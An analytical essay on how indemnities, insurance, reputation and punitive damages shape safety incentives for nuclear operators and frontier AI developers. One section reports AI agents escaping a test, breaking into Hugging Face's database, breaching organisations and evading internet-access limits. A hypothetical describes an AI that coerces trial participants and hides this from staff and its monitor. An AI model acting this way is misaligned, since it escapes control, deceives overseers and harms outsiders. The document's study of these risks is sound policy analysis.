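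The fate of the Bumpers limit suggests that contractors feared something besides the size of the potential loss, since losing a fee would not ruin a company like Bechtel. Opponents may have seen even a small right of recovery as the first step towards a larger one, or worried mainly about lawsuits and blame.

### When the state pays for precautions

The example assumes that a firm pays for its own precautions, but many of the department's contractors do not. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the department repays the contractor's allowable costs, including the cost of safety measures, and also pays it a fee. The contractor then has little reason to save money on care, though it has a reason to avoid delay if its fee depends on finishing on time.

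Suppose each dollar the department spends on precautions slows the work enough to cost the contractor five cents in fees, and an accident would cost the contractor $1 billion in future fees, which no indemnity replaces. A firm with $1 billion at stake would take no precautions if it had to pay for them itself. Because the contractor loses only five cents per dollar spent, it chooses the same precautions as a firm that pays the full cost and has $20 billion at stake. Even with a first-dollar indemnity, the contractor has the department spend $139 million a year, which lowers the risk to 0.5%.

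The result changes quickly with the cost of delay. At 25 cents on the dollar, the contractor takes no precautions. An operator on a tight deadline may therefore neglect safety measures even when they cost it no money. A department that wants such an operator to take more care could do more by changing how it awards fees than by changing who pays damages.

Making the contractor liable could also lead it to spend too much of the government's money. If delay again costs five cents on the dollar, a contractor with $10 billion in assets to lose as well as the $1 billion in fees would want $378 million a year in precautions, compared with the ideal $300 million. Society would still be better off than with the indemnity, because precautions plus expected harm would total about $424 million a year instead of $639 million.

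Fixed-price contracts are more worrying, because the contractor pays for each extra precaution out of its own profit while the indemnity still covers its damages. The government therefore bears most of the cost if the contractor takes too little care. The Department of Energy began moving towards these contracts after 1988 to save money and put more financial risk on contractors. It may well have been right when it argued in 1999 that the indemnity was essential to this change, because contractors would accept more commercial risk but not the risk of a nuclear accident.

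Cost reimbursement affects step (5) in another way. The department already repays most of its contractors' liabilities for ordinary, non-nuclear accidents, and it said in 1999 that it would probably treat nuclear claims in much the same way if the Price-Anderson indemnity ended. For a contractor on such terms, the indemnity removes less than the example suggests, because the government would probably repay most of the liability anyway. This reason does not depend on whether the contractor is judgment-proof.

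Under that second promise, however, the department does not repay claims that result from wilful misconduct, bad faith or a failure by the contractor's management to use prudent business judgment. If these exclusions applied to nuclear accidents, ending the indemnity would give the government much of what Metzenbaum wanted.

### The state's reason to supervise

Promising to pay also gives the government a reason to prevent accidents. Federal law restricts lawsuits against the government over its own conduct, so without the indemnity it might owe the victims of a contractor's accident very little. With the indemnity, the government, which owns the plant and writes the contract, has billions of dollars at stake. If it expected to pay the full $100 billion in the example and could dictate its contractor's precautions, it would choose the ideal $300 million a year. If it expected to pay only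 up to the $13.7 billion ceiling, it would choose about $101 million, and the risk would be 0.7%.

Both figures assume that the government behaves like a single careful owner. But programme officials must fund precautions from this year's budget, while the damages might fall due decades later. The Price-Anderson Act also lets the Department of Energy promise indemnities without having the money set aside, so the promise doesn't reduce a programme's current funds. In 2023 the department described its nuclear safety enforcement office as a counterbalance to the schedule and budget priorities of its programme offices, which suggests that the prospect of paying damages had not made those offices careful enough.

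The early record is poor. The government owned the Fernald plant and had agreed to indemnify its operator, yet the activities that led to lawsuits continued from the 1950s to the 1980s. The Hanford site in Washington State began releasing radioactive material in the 1940s, and no federal emission standards existed at the time of the releases for which people later sued.

Supervision became stricter after 1988, when Congress raised the ceiling on the contractors' indemnity from $500 million to more than $7 billion. That year Congress also authorised the civil penalties and created an independent board to oversee safety at defence nuclear sites. The change is consistent with a government paying more attention when it has more to lose. But Congress had other reasons to act, because Chernobyl had happened two years earlier and the Fernald neighbours were already in court.

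Ramseyer doubts public owners because voters far from a reactor gain little from making it safer, and the same doubt applies here. Claims have also cost the government little so far. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group put the two largest settlements in more than sixty years at about $453 million together. That averages less than $8 million a year, too little to make a large department change how it runs its plants.

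## Defense costs, lost business and reputation as remaining discipline

Even if the state pays an operator's damages after an accident, the operator can still lose money, customers and its reputation. These losses are part of its residual exposure, which is everything it still has to bear once insolvency, insurance or an indemnity has limited its damages. Anyone who expects an indemnified operator to stay careful is relying on this exposure being large enough to encourage care.

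In the running example of a $100 billion catastrophe, a firm takes no precautions unless an accident would cost it more than $5 billion. If the state pays all the damages, the firm's other losses must exceed $5 billion before it takes any precautions.

### Defense costs

When victims sue, a company pays lawyers to investigate the accident, find the documents it must hand over, prepare witnesses and negotiate. It also pays experts to dispute the cause of the harm and the size of the losses. Executives spend days preparing and giving testimony, and the documents may contain facts that embarrass the company or help the next victim who sues.

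Most of these costs depend on how many people sue and how hard the facts are to establish. They rise with the harm, but usually much more slowly. If 10,000 people sue over one explosion, the lawyers only have to work out its cause once.

Defense costs add nothing to the loss of a firm that an accident bankrupts. A firm worth $10 billion loses all $10 billion whether the money goes to lawyers or to victims. Defense costs therefore deter mainly firms that stay solvent, either because the accident was small or because somebody else pays the damages.

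If an indemnity pays all the damages from the catastrophe but leaves the firm with a $1 billion legal bill, the firm still spends nothing on care. The bill would have to be five times as large before it started. Defense costs do more to prevent the smaller accident from the last section, which does $1 billion of harm and has a 10% annual chance without care. If defending the suits would cost $200 million, the firm spends about $7 million a year on care, which cuts the chance to 5%. Having to pay the damages would have cut it to 1%. If the defense would cost $100 million or less, the firm spends nothing on care.

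A firm that pays its lawyers but not the damages will want to settle at almost any price, because the state pays the settlement and the firm stops paying legal fees. The state can prevent this by controlling settlements or by paying the lawyers too, and the Department of Energy does both.

eCFR's *Contractor Legal Management Requirements* (2013) sets out the department's rules. They apply to every contract for managing and operating one of its sites and to most other large contracts under which it repays costs. A contractor must tell the department at once when somebody sues it over its work, and the department may take over the defense. The contractor's lawyers must submit a budget for any lawsuit likely to cost more than $100,000 in legal fees. For hours they spend travelling without working on the case, the department repays half their usual rate. Since 2013 a contractor has also needed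 permission for any settlement that requires it to pay $25,000 or more, according to the Department of Energy's *Contractor Legal Management Requirements* (2016), a guide to the same rules.

Following the rules does not guarantee repayment, because a contracting officer decides which costs the department will accept. Under the guidance attached to the rules, fault and avoidability may affect that decision. A careless contractor might therefore have to pay its own lawyers, which gives it a small reason to take care. For a nuclear accident, the Price-Anderson indemnity also covers legal costs, but only those the department approves. The repayment rules do not apply to fixed-price contracts.

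An indemnity does less to protect a contractor from embarrassment, because victims can still sue and demand documents, and the research on military hospitals suggested that this matters. But the department's rules limit what victims can learn. They treat the contractor and the department as having "common legal and strategic interests", so the contractor can show the department its lawyers' confidential papers and still withhold them from victims. If the department then approves an early settlement, the most damaging facts may never become public.

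### What Three Mile Island cost its owner

An accident can also destroy the operator's business. On March 28, 1979, a recently opened reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and liability insurers eventually paid about $71 million for the public's claims and related litigation. The owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), faced much larger losses of its own.

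The General Accounting Office (GAO 1980) estimated that cleaning up and repairing the reactor would cost $500 million to $600 million. Replacement electricity cost GPU another $233 million in the first year and was expected to cost about $325 million in 1980. A second, undamaged reactor at the site had been ready to restart on the day of the accident, but federal regulators kept it shut, and it did not run again until 1985.

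State regulators then stopped GPU's companies from earning a return on either reactor. Two of its three operating companies could no longer sell long-term bonds, and the group depended on a credit agreement with 45 banks to pay its bills. The clean-up alone threatened more than a third of the roughly $1.4 billion GPU had invested in the three companies' shares.

Shareholders did not bear the full cost of the Three Mile Island accident. By 1981 customers had paid $202 million more for electricity than they would have without it, and insurance had covered nearly all the clean-up work done by then, according to GAO's *Financial and Operational Problems at Three Mile Island*. Customers later helped pay for the clean-up too. Citing a 1985 company press release, *Three Mile Island-2*, by the local campaign group TMIA, puts contributions to removing the reactor's fuel at $246 million from customers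 and $82 million from the company.

GPU also survived. The NRC was worried enough to study what would happen if it defaulted, in *Potential Impact of Licensee Default on Cleanup of TMI-2* (1980). But both state regulators accepted responsibility for keeping the companies viable, and by May 1982 GAO considered bankruptcy unlikely (GAO 1982). As with PG&E, the owners were protected from the full loss because customers needed the electricity.

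Even so, GPU stood to lose several times more from damage to its own business than the neighbours' claims cost. A reactor owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if somebody else pays the damages. It has much less reason to limit the harm a meltdown does to other people, because it loses the reactor whether or not radiation escapes. At Three Mile Island the containment building kept nearly all the radiation in, but the prospect of losing the reactor would not have led GPU to pay for that building.

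An indemnity weakens this incentive more if it would keep the firm in business. The owners of the $10 billion firm would lose another $20 billion in future profits if it failed. A first-dollar indemnity protects the $10 billion in assets but may not protect the profits.

| Situation | Owners' loss in an accident ($ billion) | Care ($ million a year) | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | 30 | 179 | 0.33% |
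| Indemnity, but the business fails anyway | 20 | 139 | 0.5% |
| Indemnity, and half the future profits survive | 10 | 69 | 1% |
| Indemnity, and the business carries on unharmed | 0 | 0 | 2% |

The indemnity adds about $170 million a year in expected harm if customers or regulators would close the business anyway, and ten times as much if it lets the business carry on unharmed. A state that wants to preserve the threat of closure as an incentive could pay the victims while making clear that it will not rescue the operator. But that promise is hard to believe when the state depends on what the operator produces.

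A contractor that runs a government-owned plant can lose only the contract and the fees it would have earned. As in the last section's example, the prospect of losing those fees may make it careful only if the department pays for the precautions.

### What managers stand to lose

Managers who decide how much to spend on safety can lose their jobs, bonuses and the value of their shares. These losses can be large for them but tiny compared with the harm.

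For the manager who stays at the $10 billion firm for five years, cancelling its precautions raises the chance of an accident in that time from about 5% to about 10%. If doing so earns the manager $1 million in extra bonuses, the manager gains on average unless an accident would cost him or her more than about $21 million. A chief executive with a large shareholding might lose that much, but a plant manager on a salary probably would not. The manager's loss would also be roughly the same whether the accident does $1 billion of harm or $100 billion, because either one would cost the manager the same job.

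Courts could make managers pay damages themselves, but managers are even more judgment-proof than their companies. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the Fukushima disaster. They could have paid only a tiny fraction of that, and a higher court reversed the order in 2025.

Prison is a stronger threat because it does not depend on what a manager owns, but convictions after the disasters discussed earlier have been rare. Japanese courts acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, and a Quebec jury acquitted the engineer and two other railway employees after Lac-Mégantic. Six JCO employees received suspended sentences for the Tokai-mura accident. Proving that a particular person's decision caused a disaster is difficult, especially when the decision was not to act.

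An indemnity may cover damages that a manager owes to victims, but it does not prevent dismissal or prosecution, so managers still have something to fear. In 1988 Congress made it a crime for the staff of an indemnified nuclear contractor to break safety rules knowingly and wilfully if the violation caused, or would have caused, an accident. But a penalty that depends on what managers knew gives them a reason not to find out, and several of the firms in the earlier disasters seem to have known too little about their own risks.

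### Reputation among customers and strangers

News of an accident may lead customers to leave, lenders to charge more and good employees to look elsewhere. Economists estimate the company's total loss from the accident using its share price. If news of a chemical spill cuts a company's value by $20 million more than market movements would explain, investors expect the spill to cost it $20 million. If the fines, damages and clean-up also come to $20 million, investors expect no further loss from a damaged reputation.

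Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to American companies that broke environmental rules. Their sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148, according to a summary by the fund manager Mirova. They measured share prices over the two days around the first press report of each case. The companies lost significant value, but the loss was about the same size as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. They concluded that the law disciplines polluters more than reputation does.

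Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and again found no significant loss of reputation on average. Share-price losses were smaller in more recent cases. Wehrly worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent check, but the new data make it less likely that the original result was specific to its period.

The method is imprecise because investors have to guess the eventual penalty when a story first breaks. The earlier paper *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) found that penalties were highly variable and hard to predict. The method could therefore miss a modest loss of reputation. Most environmental violations are also far from catastrophic, so the result may not hold for an accident that dominates the news for months.

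Companies that deceive their own investors suffer much more. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* applies a similar method to companies that misreported their accounts. Part of the fall in value corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, but two thirds of the fall came from lost reputation, which cost the companies over 7.5 times as much as the legal penalties.

The difference probably arises because investors and customers can stop dealing with a firm that harms them, while a chemical plant's neighbours typically do no business with it that they could withdraw. An investor who has read one set of false accounts will trust the next set less and demand a higher return. After a spill, the plant's customers get the same chemicals at the same price as before. Some may stop buying out of conscience or because they doubt a careless company's products, but the share prices suggest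 that few do.

This weakens the claim that reputation will keep an operator careful once the state pays its damages. If investors react to harm done to strangers mainly because they expect the company to pay for it, an indemnity that covers damages from the first dollar removes much of that reaction. They would still react to any fines the state imposed. Reputation should deter more when an accident also hurts customers, as a plane crash does.

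### When one accident damages a whole industry

A single company's customers may not leave after a disaster, but voters and regulators can turn against the whole industry. After Three Mile Island, nobody ordered a new reactor in the United States for almost three decades, though orders had nearly stopped before the accident. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to similarly damage the reputation of every AI developer.

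This could make the reputational loss from a catastrophe very large, and an indemnity would not remove it. But the company that causes the accident bears only its own share. Suppose a catastrophe at any of five similar firms would cost each of them $4 billion in lost business. The industry would lose $20 billion, and a single owner of all five would spend enough to reduce each firm's annual risk from 2% to 0.5%. Separate owners would each count only their own $4 billion, which is below the $5 billion threshold, and would take no precautions. Much like the plant's neighbours, the other four firms would bear losses that the plant's owner does not take into account.

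American nuclear utilities have a reason to watch each other, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. The teams include engineers on loan from other utilities, and INPO shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives. A badly run plant therefore embarrasses its managers in front of people who understand what is wrong with it. INPO does not publish the ratings, which probably makes plant staff more candid but prevents outsiders from judging whether the inspections work.

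INPO also had help from federal regulators, who shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Since the regulators had already closed the plant, the case does not show how much INPO could have achieved by itself.

The utilities offered money as well as inspectors. They committed to sharing the cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island, according to GAO's *The Cleanup Effort at the TMI Nuclear Generating Station* (1982). A Senate bill would have limited the contributions to companies licensed to operate nuclear plants, which had the most to lose if the clean-up failed.

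Nuclear utilities were unusually well placed to cooperate on safety. Most sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety methods without losing customers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they also owed money for accidents at each other's reactors. AI developers compete for the same customers and might gain business from a rival's accident. Department of Energy contractors also compete for contracts, and they owe nothing for one another's nuclear accidents.

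### A contractor with one customer

Reputation might discipline a government contractor more effectively than an ordinary company. The contractor's only customer, the government, owns the site, can read the inspection reports, and can cut the contractor's fee or give the work to someone else. If the government has indemnified the contractor, it also has a financial reason to be angry about an accident, because it must cover the damages.

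The Department of Energy has used these powers. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste burst in an underground repository in New Mexico because staff at the Los Alamos laboratory had packed it with the wrong absorbent. The department cut the operator's fee for the year by about 90% and later opened the contract to competition. In 2018 a new consortium won it that included the University of California, which had also been a partner in the previous operator.

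Few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, so the department can't rule many of them out. Unlike an ordinary customer with a faulty product, its officials also share the blame for an accident, because they chose the contractor, approved its budget and supervised its work. They may therefore prefer to describe a failure as bad luck.

Secrecy makes it easier to avoid blame. If the work is classified, the press, Congress and the contractor's other customers may not hear about an accident for years. The public learned the scale of the Hanford site's early radioactive releases only in 1986, when the Department of Energy opened thousands of pages of records. DuPont, which ran the site when the releases began, had left forty years earlier. The department can still punish a contractor for an accident that is kept secret, but its officials can decide whether anyone else finds out.

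### OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins of 2026

*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during security tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they were widely reported and mainly harmed outsiders, so they are a reasonable test of whether customers leave an AI company that has harmed somebody else.

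Customers did not leave in visibly large numbers. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion between July and September. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, slightly more than in the previous quarter, and that Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion.

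Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over the quarter, which was slow by its recent standards. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. He also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data. Those customers were worried about themselves, which fits the pattern in the studies of reputation.

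OpenAI's annualised revenue then stalled at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, nearly 20% below its own target, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). This is a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, but it takes an ordinary explanation from the Journal, that customers disliked a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, had risen from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after it launched GPT-6 in September, and then fell to the mid-30s. The share peaked only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

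Neither comparison rules out a loss of reputation. Both companies had incidents, so customers who disapproved of both had no obvious reason to switch between them. The popularity of a new model may also have masked losses that would have been visible in a quieter quarter. The figures do suggest that any such losses were small compared with the effect of a better or worse product.

Investors seem to have reacted more to OpenAI's finances than to its agents. In late October the company cut the valuation for its new funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Earlier that month, investors had learned that its revenue was about $50 billion, not the widely reported $70 billion, which included money belonging to its partners. The lower valuation was still well above the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*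 (Reuters, 2026).

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of more than $1 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Its prospectus warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These warnings are weak evidence that reputation influences the company's conduct, since a prospectus lists every risk that investors might later sue over. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus contained little about risks to people other than investors.

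The government had a more obvious effect on Anthropic's business than disapproving customers did. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) recounts two episodes from the prospectus. In February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In June, export restrictions on two models led the company to disable them for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. Both episodes came before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. They show how much a government can harm a company it is in a dispute with, whether or not the dispute is about safety.

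Both companies did change their conduct for a time. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training of OpenAI's latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Such pauses put a company at a disadvantage in a competitive industry, so the companies were under some pressure to be more careful.

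It is much harder to tell whether that was concern for their reputations. They may have feared lawsuits or new regulation, or realised that they could not control their models. Accounts of a further OpenAI pause in September support different explanations. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had got round limits on its internet access during training, which suggests that OpenAI was worried about control. The Associated Press reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, so the company may have been worried about the reaction to that disclosure.

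The pauses were also temporary. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a lasting slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins in. This is what one would expect if every developer shares the damage from a catastrophe but only the one that slows down loses customers. Neither company had a government indemnity when it paused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had refused to give AI developers a liability shield and called the Hugging Face break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management. Because the companies' own money was at stake, we cannot infer from the pauses how careful they would have been if the government had promised to pay.

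## Proposals to make liability count before a catastrophe

Most proposals to make liability deter firms that could not pay for a catastrophe would charge someone for the risk beforehand, while there is still money to collect. If lawmakers could make liability deter these firms, an indemnity would remove far more deterrence than it does now.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

The simplest proposal is a minimum asset requirement, which keeps poor firms out of the business. In the running example of a $100 billion accident, suppose the law required firms to have at least $40 billion in assets. The $10 billion firm, which runs a 1% risk of the accident each year, would have to leave. A firm with $40 billion would stay and spend the same $208 million a year on care as before. The requirement removes the firms with the least reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the remaining firms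 more careful.

A minimum asset requirement also excludes some firms that ought to stay. The $10 billion firm's plant costs society $1,069 million a year in care and expected harm, so it is worth having if it earns $2 billion a year. Shavell's 2005 article on these requirements shows that the best minimum is always lower than the harm. A firm whose assets fall just short of the harm is almost as careful as one that can pay in full, so banning it would do more harm than good.

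Alternatively, the law can let a firm cover the shortfall with liability insurance. The insurance would have to be compulsory, because a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has no reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 has a 10% chance of doing $50,000 of harm, an expected loss to that person of $1,000. Buying $1,000 of cover at a fair price of $100 raises the expected loss to $1,090, because the buyer is now paying for harm that the victims would otherwise have borne.

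Suppose the law makes the $10 billion firm buy $90 billion of insurance on top of its own assets, and the insurer can see what precautions the firm takes. A fair premium is the annual probability of a catastrophe times $90 billion. The firm then faces these choices, in millions of dollars a year.

| Care | Annual risk | Premium | Firm's cost: care, premium and expected loss of its own assets |
|---|---|---|---|
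| 0 | 2% | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 69 | 1% | 900 | 1,069 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 90 | 400 |

The firm now chooses to spend the ideal $300 million on care, although it is no richer than before. The premium also gives managers who expect to leave before any accident a reason to maintain that spending. Cutting care from $300 million to $69 million saves $231 million but adds $810 million to the premium, so it lowers this year's profit even if no accident occurs.

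All of this fails if the insurer cannot observe how much care the firm takes. It must then charge its expected annual payout, about $1 billion for this firm, however careful the firm is. Paying that premium leaves the firm with only $9 billion to lose, so it cuts its spending on care from $69 million to about $59 million, and the risk rises to 1.1%. This differs from the usual moral hazard, in which people take less care because the insurer will bear their loss. Here the firm loses everything in an accident with or without the policy. If the policy also covered the firm's own $10 billion, the usual moral hazard would apply too, and the firm would spend nothing on care.

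Even then, the insurance does some good. The firm now bears about $1.2 billion a year in care, premium and expected losses, so it would give up the plant in the earlier example, which earned $600 million and should never have been built. Shavell concludes that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care the firm takes, and that either may be better when they cannot. He adds that both requirements tend to do harm when the likely victims are the firm's own customers and already take the danger into account when deciding whether to buy.

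The insurer must also have enough money at stake, unlike the one that covered the fertilizer depot in West, Texas. Insurers can be judgment-proof too. One that would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion of a $90 billion loss has little reason to charge for the other $70 billion. AI developers can't buy nearly this much cover today, and Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests raising more from investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

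### What cyber insurance did for security

Supporters of compulsory insurance for AI developers often cite car insurance as an example. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well each car model avoids hitting pedestrians, because the insurers pay for crashes.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss expanding it, in the hope that insurers would learn which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) argues that it has done little for security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Their long questionnaires about precautions can show that a company encrypts its data, but not whether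 it does so properly. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

In the model's terms, these insurers could not observe care, so their customers had little to gain by taking more.

Some of the cyber insurers' ignorance about security was deliberate. Insurers that inspected customers' systems risked losing business to rivals that only asked for a completed form. After an attack, the lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes avoided recording the details because victims might use them in court, so the insurers never learned which safeguards had failed. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) predicts that AI insurers will likewise help customers limit their liability without making AI systems safer. It makes an exception for harms such as driverless car crashes, which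 are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from.

Trout accepts that insurance often fails in this way and tries to specify when it does not. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks from a few large developers, ideally through a single specialised insurer. Developers could not switch to a less demanding rival, and the insurer would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. Insurance for nuclear power has worked roughly like this. Trout would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a captive does not have to bring in outside money or an outside opinion.

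Removing competition would deal with insurers' reluctance to inspect, but inspectors would still need to know what to look for. Nuclear engineers broadly agree on what makes a reactor safe, whereas Schwarcz and Wolff find little consensus on how to make AI safe beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. An insurer could still reward the precautions it understood, but a developer would then have a reason to spend on those and neglect the rest.

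### Using what rival developers know

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one leading AI firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. The people best able to judge an AI developer's precautions mostly work for other AI developers, and this liability would give them a reason to examine those precautions. The proposal is based on the guaranty associations through which American insurers cover the policies of a member that fails.

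Suppose five firms have $10 billion each. After a $100 billion accident at one of them, victims would collect $50 billion instead of $10 billion. The firm that caused the accident would lose the same $10 billion as before, so it has no more reason of its own to take care and still spends $69 million. But the other four stand to lose $40 billion in total. If all five could agree on precautions and enforce them, each would spend about $230 million, which would cut its annual risk to 0.2%. Without an enforceable agreement, they would not take these extra precautions. Friedman expects firms to negotiate safety standards, share safety tools and pay for audits, and he suggests an exemption from antitrust law to allow this.

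Each firm's share would depend on how risky it was, which is meant to reward care even without pressure from rivals. But Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are mostly measures of scale, much like the ones cyber insurers use, and a firm could not lower them by being more careful.

The payments that American reactor owners owe after an accident at anyone's plant are a partial precedent. The blogger Reddy credits the payments with helping to create INPO, the utilities' inspection body. The timing suggests a smaller role, since Congress introduced the payments in 1975 and the utilities founded INPO only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

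Friedman considers whether firms would grow careless because others would pay. His main safeguard is that the rivals owe nothing until the firm at fault has spent all its assets. He has doubts about this himself, since the failing firm might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might go to somebody less scrupulous. The same worry applies more strongly to the whole scheme, because in the example one firm's accident bankrupts all five, including the most careful.

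A mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, could give rivals the power to inspect one another, which they would have to negotiate themselves under Friedman's proposal. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual for the leading AI companies. They want it to enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. They favor the reviews partly because so few lawsuits establish what went wrong. If the mutual could also base each member's premium on the care it took, careless companies would pay more every year, as they would with an ordinary insurer that could observe care.

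There is a nuclear precedent for this too. The utilities' mutual requires its members to belong to INPO, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, so a utility that left INPO would also lose its insurance. A mutual would be harder for AI companies, because they would have to show direct competitors how their systems work. There are also very few of them, so a mutual could not spread a large loss widely. With $50 billion between them, the five firms in the example would each aim to spend $230 million on care, because the other half of the harm would fall on the public, which has no vote in a mutual.

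Poor firms are also unlikely to join unless the law requires it, for the same reason that they would not buy ordinary insurance. The proposal comes from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Kvist co-founded an AI insurance company, and Trout (2026) disclosed in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he worked there as a research fellow.

### Damages for near misses

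Punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, are another way besides insurance to collect before a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts award them whenever a smaller accident shows that a much larger one was possible.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the staff and from the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $1 billion, so the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages and each participant receives $10.1 million. (Weil's own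 figure for the chance is one in 500, which doubles the punitive damages.) The $10 billion firm can pay these damages, though it could never pay $1 trillion.

The punitive damages depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and would fall to $100 million if the jury put it at one in 10,000. A jury in a case about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face would have to decide how likely agents that broke into one company were to do something catastrophic, and experts for the two sides might well differ by a factor of a hundred. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such erratic awards would lead firms to take more care, and suggests that firms might find good lawyers a safer investment. Weil accepts that the estimate is hard but points out that any policy on AI risk relies on one, at least implicitly. The jury would at least have seen evidence of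 how the system failed.

The right award also depends on how often risky systems give a warning. In the example, the award covers the full risk only if deploying the system was certain to lead to a lawsuit like this one. If the chance was one in ten, the firm could expect to pay $100 million for a risk that costs society $1 billion. To correct for this, the court would have to award $10 billion, which is everything the firm owns. If the chance was one in a hundred, the court would have to award $100 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. Weil agrees that his proposal works badly if warnings are unlikely.

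Firms might also prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. In the earlier example, the firm spends $23 million to keep the annual chance of a $1 billion accident at 1%. If punitive damages raised the firm's cost per accident to $10 billion, it would spend $46 million and cut the chance to 0.1%. If those precautions did nothing to prevent the catastrophe, it would remain as likely as before, with a tenth as many warnings. If they worked against both, the public would gain twice. Weil sees no strong reason to expect precautions to prevent only the smaller accidents, but AI gives some grounds for concern, since a developer could train a system out of small, visible misbehaviour without removing whatever caused it.

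Courts may lack the authority to do this. Existing law reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could rarely prove. Judges have also been reluctant, on constitutional grounds, to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, and here they are a hundred times as large. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. But they could not override a constitutional limit, and Trout thinks the awards might exceed one.

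### Tort law or regulation

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung treat tort law as a supplement to regulation. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They raise the problem of insolvency and add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair. Victims may be unable to trace their injury to a particular AI system, and a case can take years to reach judgment.

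They also describe a kind of winner's curse, in which the developers that believe their models are safe, rightly or wrongly, release the most. Damages do little to restrain a company that does not expect to cause an accident, whereas a regulation applies whatever the company believes. Negligence law can even discourage a company from investigating its own models, because victims could use its findings to show that the company knew of the danger.

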